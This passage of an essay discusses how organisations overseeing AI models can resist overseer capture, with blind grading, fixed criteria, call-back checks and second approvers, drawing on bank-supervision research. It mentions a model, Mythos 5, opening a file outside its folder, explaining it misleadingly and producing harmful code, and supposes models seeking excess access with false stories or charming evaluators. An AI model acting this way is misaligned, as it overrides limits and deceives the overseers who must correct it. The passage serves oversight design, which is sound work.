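An organisation could permanently separate the job of talking to a model from the job of judging it. One evaluator would talk to the model and record what happened, and a colleague who had never used the model would read the record and decide the verdict. This would make the stranger test standard practice. The same arrangement could work for operators, who would grant only a model's routine requests themselves and pass unusual ones to a colleague.

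Separation can also fail if the person who decides has private contacts or ignores the people who did the work. In GAO's 2024 study of the FDIC, examiners described potentially inappropriate informal meetings involving case managers, and managers who overrode their assessments without consulting them or giving adequate support, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. The colleague who decides the verdict should therefore not talk with the model separately, and should explain any disagreement with the evaluator in writing.

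That colleague may already like the model from using it elsewhere. Hiding its name and mixing its records with those of other models would reduce this problem, just as universities hide students' names from exam markers. Small talk in an anonymous record can still charm the colleague, so someone should remove that too.

Explanations are harder to deal with because the model's account of why it opened the file may be true and still make a serious act sound harmless, as Mythos 5's reasoning did. One solution is for the grader to see only what the model did, write down a provisional grade, and then read the explanation. If she changes the grade, she has to name the fact that changed her mind. A misleading folder label would count if she had checked the label herself, but an impression that the model was sincere would not.

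### Fixed questions and criteria

Who the overseer is can matter even without rapport. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Experts?*, found that they could partly predict an American bank's rating from who examined it, even after accounting for the bank's condition. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that strictness also varied over time, with examiners most lenient during the global financial crisis and strictest in 2014, after Congress had tightened the rules.

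Written criteria leave less room for such differences. The Argentine bank also used a computer to calculate a rating from information such as cash flow and collateral. This rating did not change systematically as rotation approached, while the officers' own ratings did. An evaluator could similarly follow a rule that opening any file outside the assigned folder is "serious" unless the written instructions named that file. She would have to agree to the rule before her first session, because after three weeks she might write it with this model in mind.

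Strict criteria can miss things that a good examiner would notice. In the American ratings, the examiners' departures from the predictions helped to forecast how banks would behave, so their judgement contained useful information. An organisation could ask for one score based on the written criteria and another based on the evaluator's own judgement. If her own score became steadily more generous than the other over several weeks, someone should find out why. She may have learned something that the criteria overlook or become fond of the model.

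Fixed wording can also protect information about the test. If an evaluator corrects a model's wrong guesses and stays silent about its right ones, her silence reveals which guesses are right. If she answers every remark about the test with the same sentence, such as "I can't discuss the schedule", her reply doesn't show whether the model guessed correctly. Asking every model the same core questions would also help, because she would be less likely to reveal a particular worry by improvising a question.

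### Checking an unusual request

Banks often tell customers who receive a suspicious call to hang up and ring the number on their card. This works because the caller doesn't control that number. An operator can check a model's request for unusual access in a similar way. If the stated reason is a failed backup, she can look at the backup system herself. She can confirm a colleague's claimed approval by asking the colleague, using contact details that the model did not supply.

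A check needs a rule for what to do if it fails. The tax officials who couldn't find the caller in the directory changed their passwords anyway. A better rule is to refuse the request until someone confirms it. A bystander's test and the maintainer's refusal stopped Mythos 5's harmful code in much the same way.

This rule should work well against false stories because it tests them directly, but it does much less against rapport. An operator may confirm that the backup failed and then grant the model far more access than the repair needs because she likes it. She could guard against this by deciding how much access the repair requires before she looks at how much the model requested.

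### What a second approver adds

Another common rule is that two people must approve anything important. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

In the Twente phone calls, 46% of the people without a remembered warning ran a program for a stranger. Nobody has measured how often operators give in to a model, so this rate is only borrowed for illustration. If each approver gives in with probability *p*, and the correlation between their decisions is *ρ*, then:

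probability that both give in = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The first part, *p*², is the probability if the two approvers decide independently. The second part adds the cases in which whatever sways one also sways the other.

| Correlation between approvers | Calculation with *p* = 0.46 | Probability that both give in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.46² | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.46² + 0.5 × 0.46 × 0.54 | 0.34 |
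| 1 (always agree) | 0.46² + 1 × 0.46 × 0.54 | 0.46 |

Adding a second approver who decides independently of the first cuts the risk of a concession by more than half, from 0.46 to 0.21. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, the risk falls by only about a quarter, because when one approver gives in, the other also does 73% of the time. If the two always agree, adding the second approver doesn't reduce the risk.

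Two operators' decisions could be correlated because they worked with the same friendly model, read the same persuasive explanation or trusted each other's judgement. Chinese public companies need at least two auditors to sign their audit reports, as He and colleagues note, but this requirement did not prevent the leniency associated with old university ties. To be more independent, the second approver should have little contact with the model, read the logs before the model's explanation, and decide before learning what her colleague chose.

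A second approver also blocks more legitimate requests. If each approver wrongly refuses 5% of them, and the two decide independently, almost 10% will fail. Most organisations would accept that for administrator rights to a server, but not for permission to read a log file.

### Which rules have the best evidence?

No trial has tested these rules on people who oversee a model they like. The table ranks the rules by the best evidence from other settings.

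| Rule | Best evidence | What the evidence concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment with back-checks | Randomised field trial by Duflo and colleagues | Auditors' financial incentives |
| Rotation | Field study by Hertzberg and colleagues and laboratory experiments | Careers and bribes |
| Fixed criteria | Comparison of computer and human ratings in the same field study | Careers |
| Separating contact from decision | Indirect support from the same field study | Careers |
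| Second approval | Plausible, supported by a calculation | Independent mistakes |
| Blind grading | Plausible | Liking a particular model |
| Call-back checks | Plausible | False stories |

The ranking reflects how well researchers have tested each rule, not how much it would help. Back-checks come first, but the trial that supports them was mainly about money. Blind grading comes near the bottom, although it is one of the few rules that deal directly with liking. An organisation can try blind grading on written records with little effort, without waiting for a field trial.

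The best rule also depends on the overseer's job. Blind grading suits raters because they already work mostly from written answers. Call-back checks and second approvals are more useful to operators. A manager who rarely talks to the model needs to know how favourable reports about it reached her and whether anyone outside the team has checked them.

### Would distance cost evaluators insight?

Many of these rules limit people's contact with the model, so they may hide behaviour that appears only after a long conversation. For example, a model might start to agree with everything an evaluator says once it has weeks of notes about her, and a colleague who reads one short session would miss this.

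Research on human overseers gives this objection some support. Beyhaghi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which regulators closed offices, and nearby banks were then supervised less effectively and took more risks. Crewe, writing about prisons in England and Wales, argues that shallow contact between officers and prisoners undermines rehabilitation and may make officers careless with their authority. Evaluators who never talk to models might similarly write criteria that make little sense in practice.

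An organisation can let an evaluator talk to a model for as long as she likes if a colleague makes the decision. She would mark the passages that worried or reassured her, and the colleague could check whether they support her impression. This is possible because a written conversation with a model leaves a complete transcript, whereas much of what a bank examiner learns on site comes from meetings that nobody records word for word.

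Some insight will still be lost, because a colleague who reads marked passages may miss a gradual change that the evaluator noticed over several weeks. One compromise is to let the evaluator demand further investigation on a hunch, but require evidence in the transcript before her good opinion of the model can make a verdict more lenient. This would sometimes be unfair to a model that had behaved well, and it would take more of her colleagues' time. An organisation that could not spare that time could limit the rule to cases where a wrong "pass" would do serious harm.
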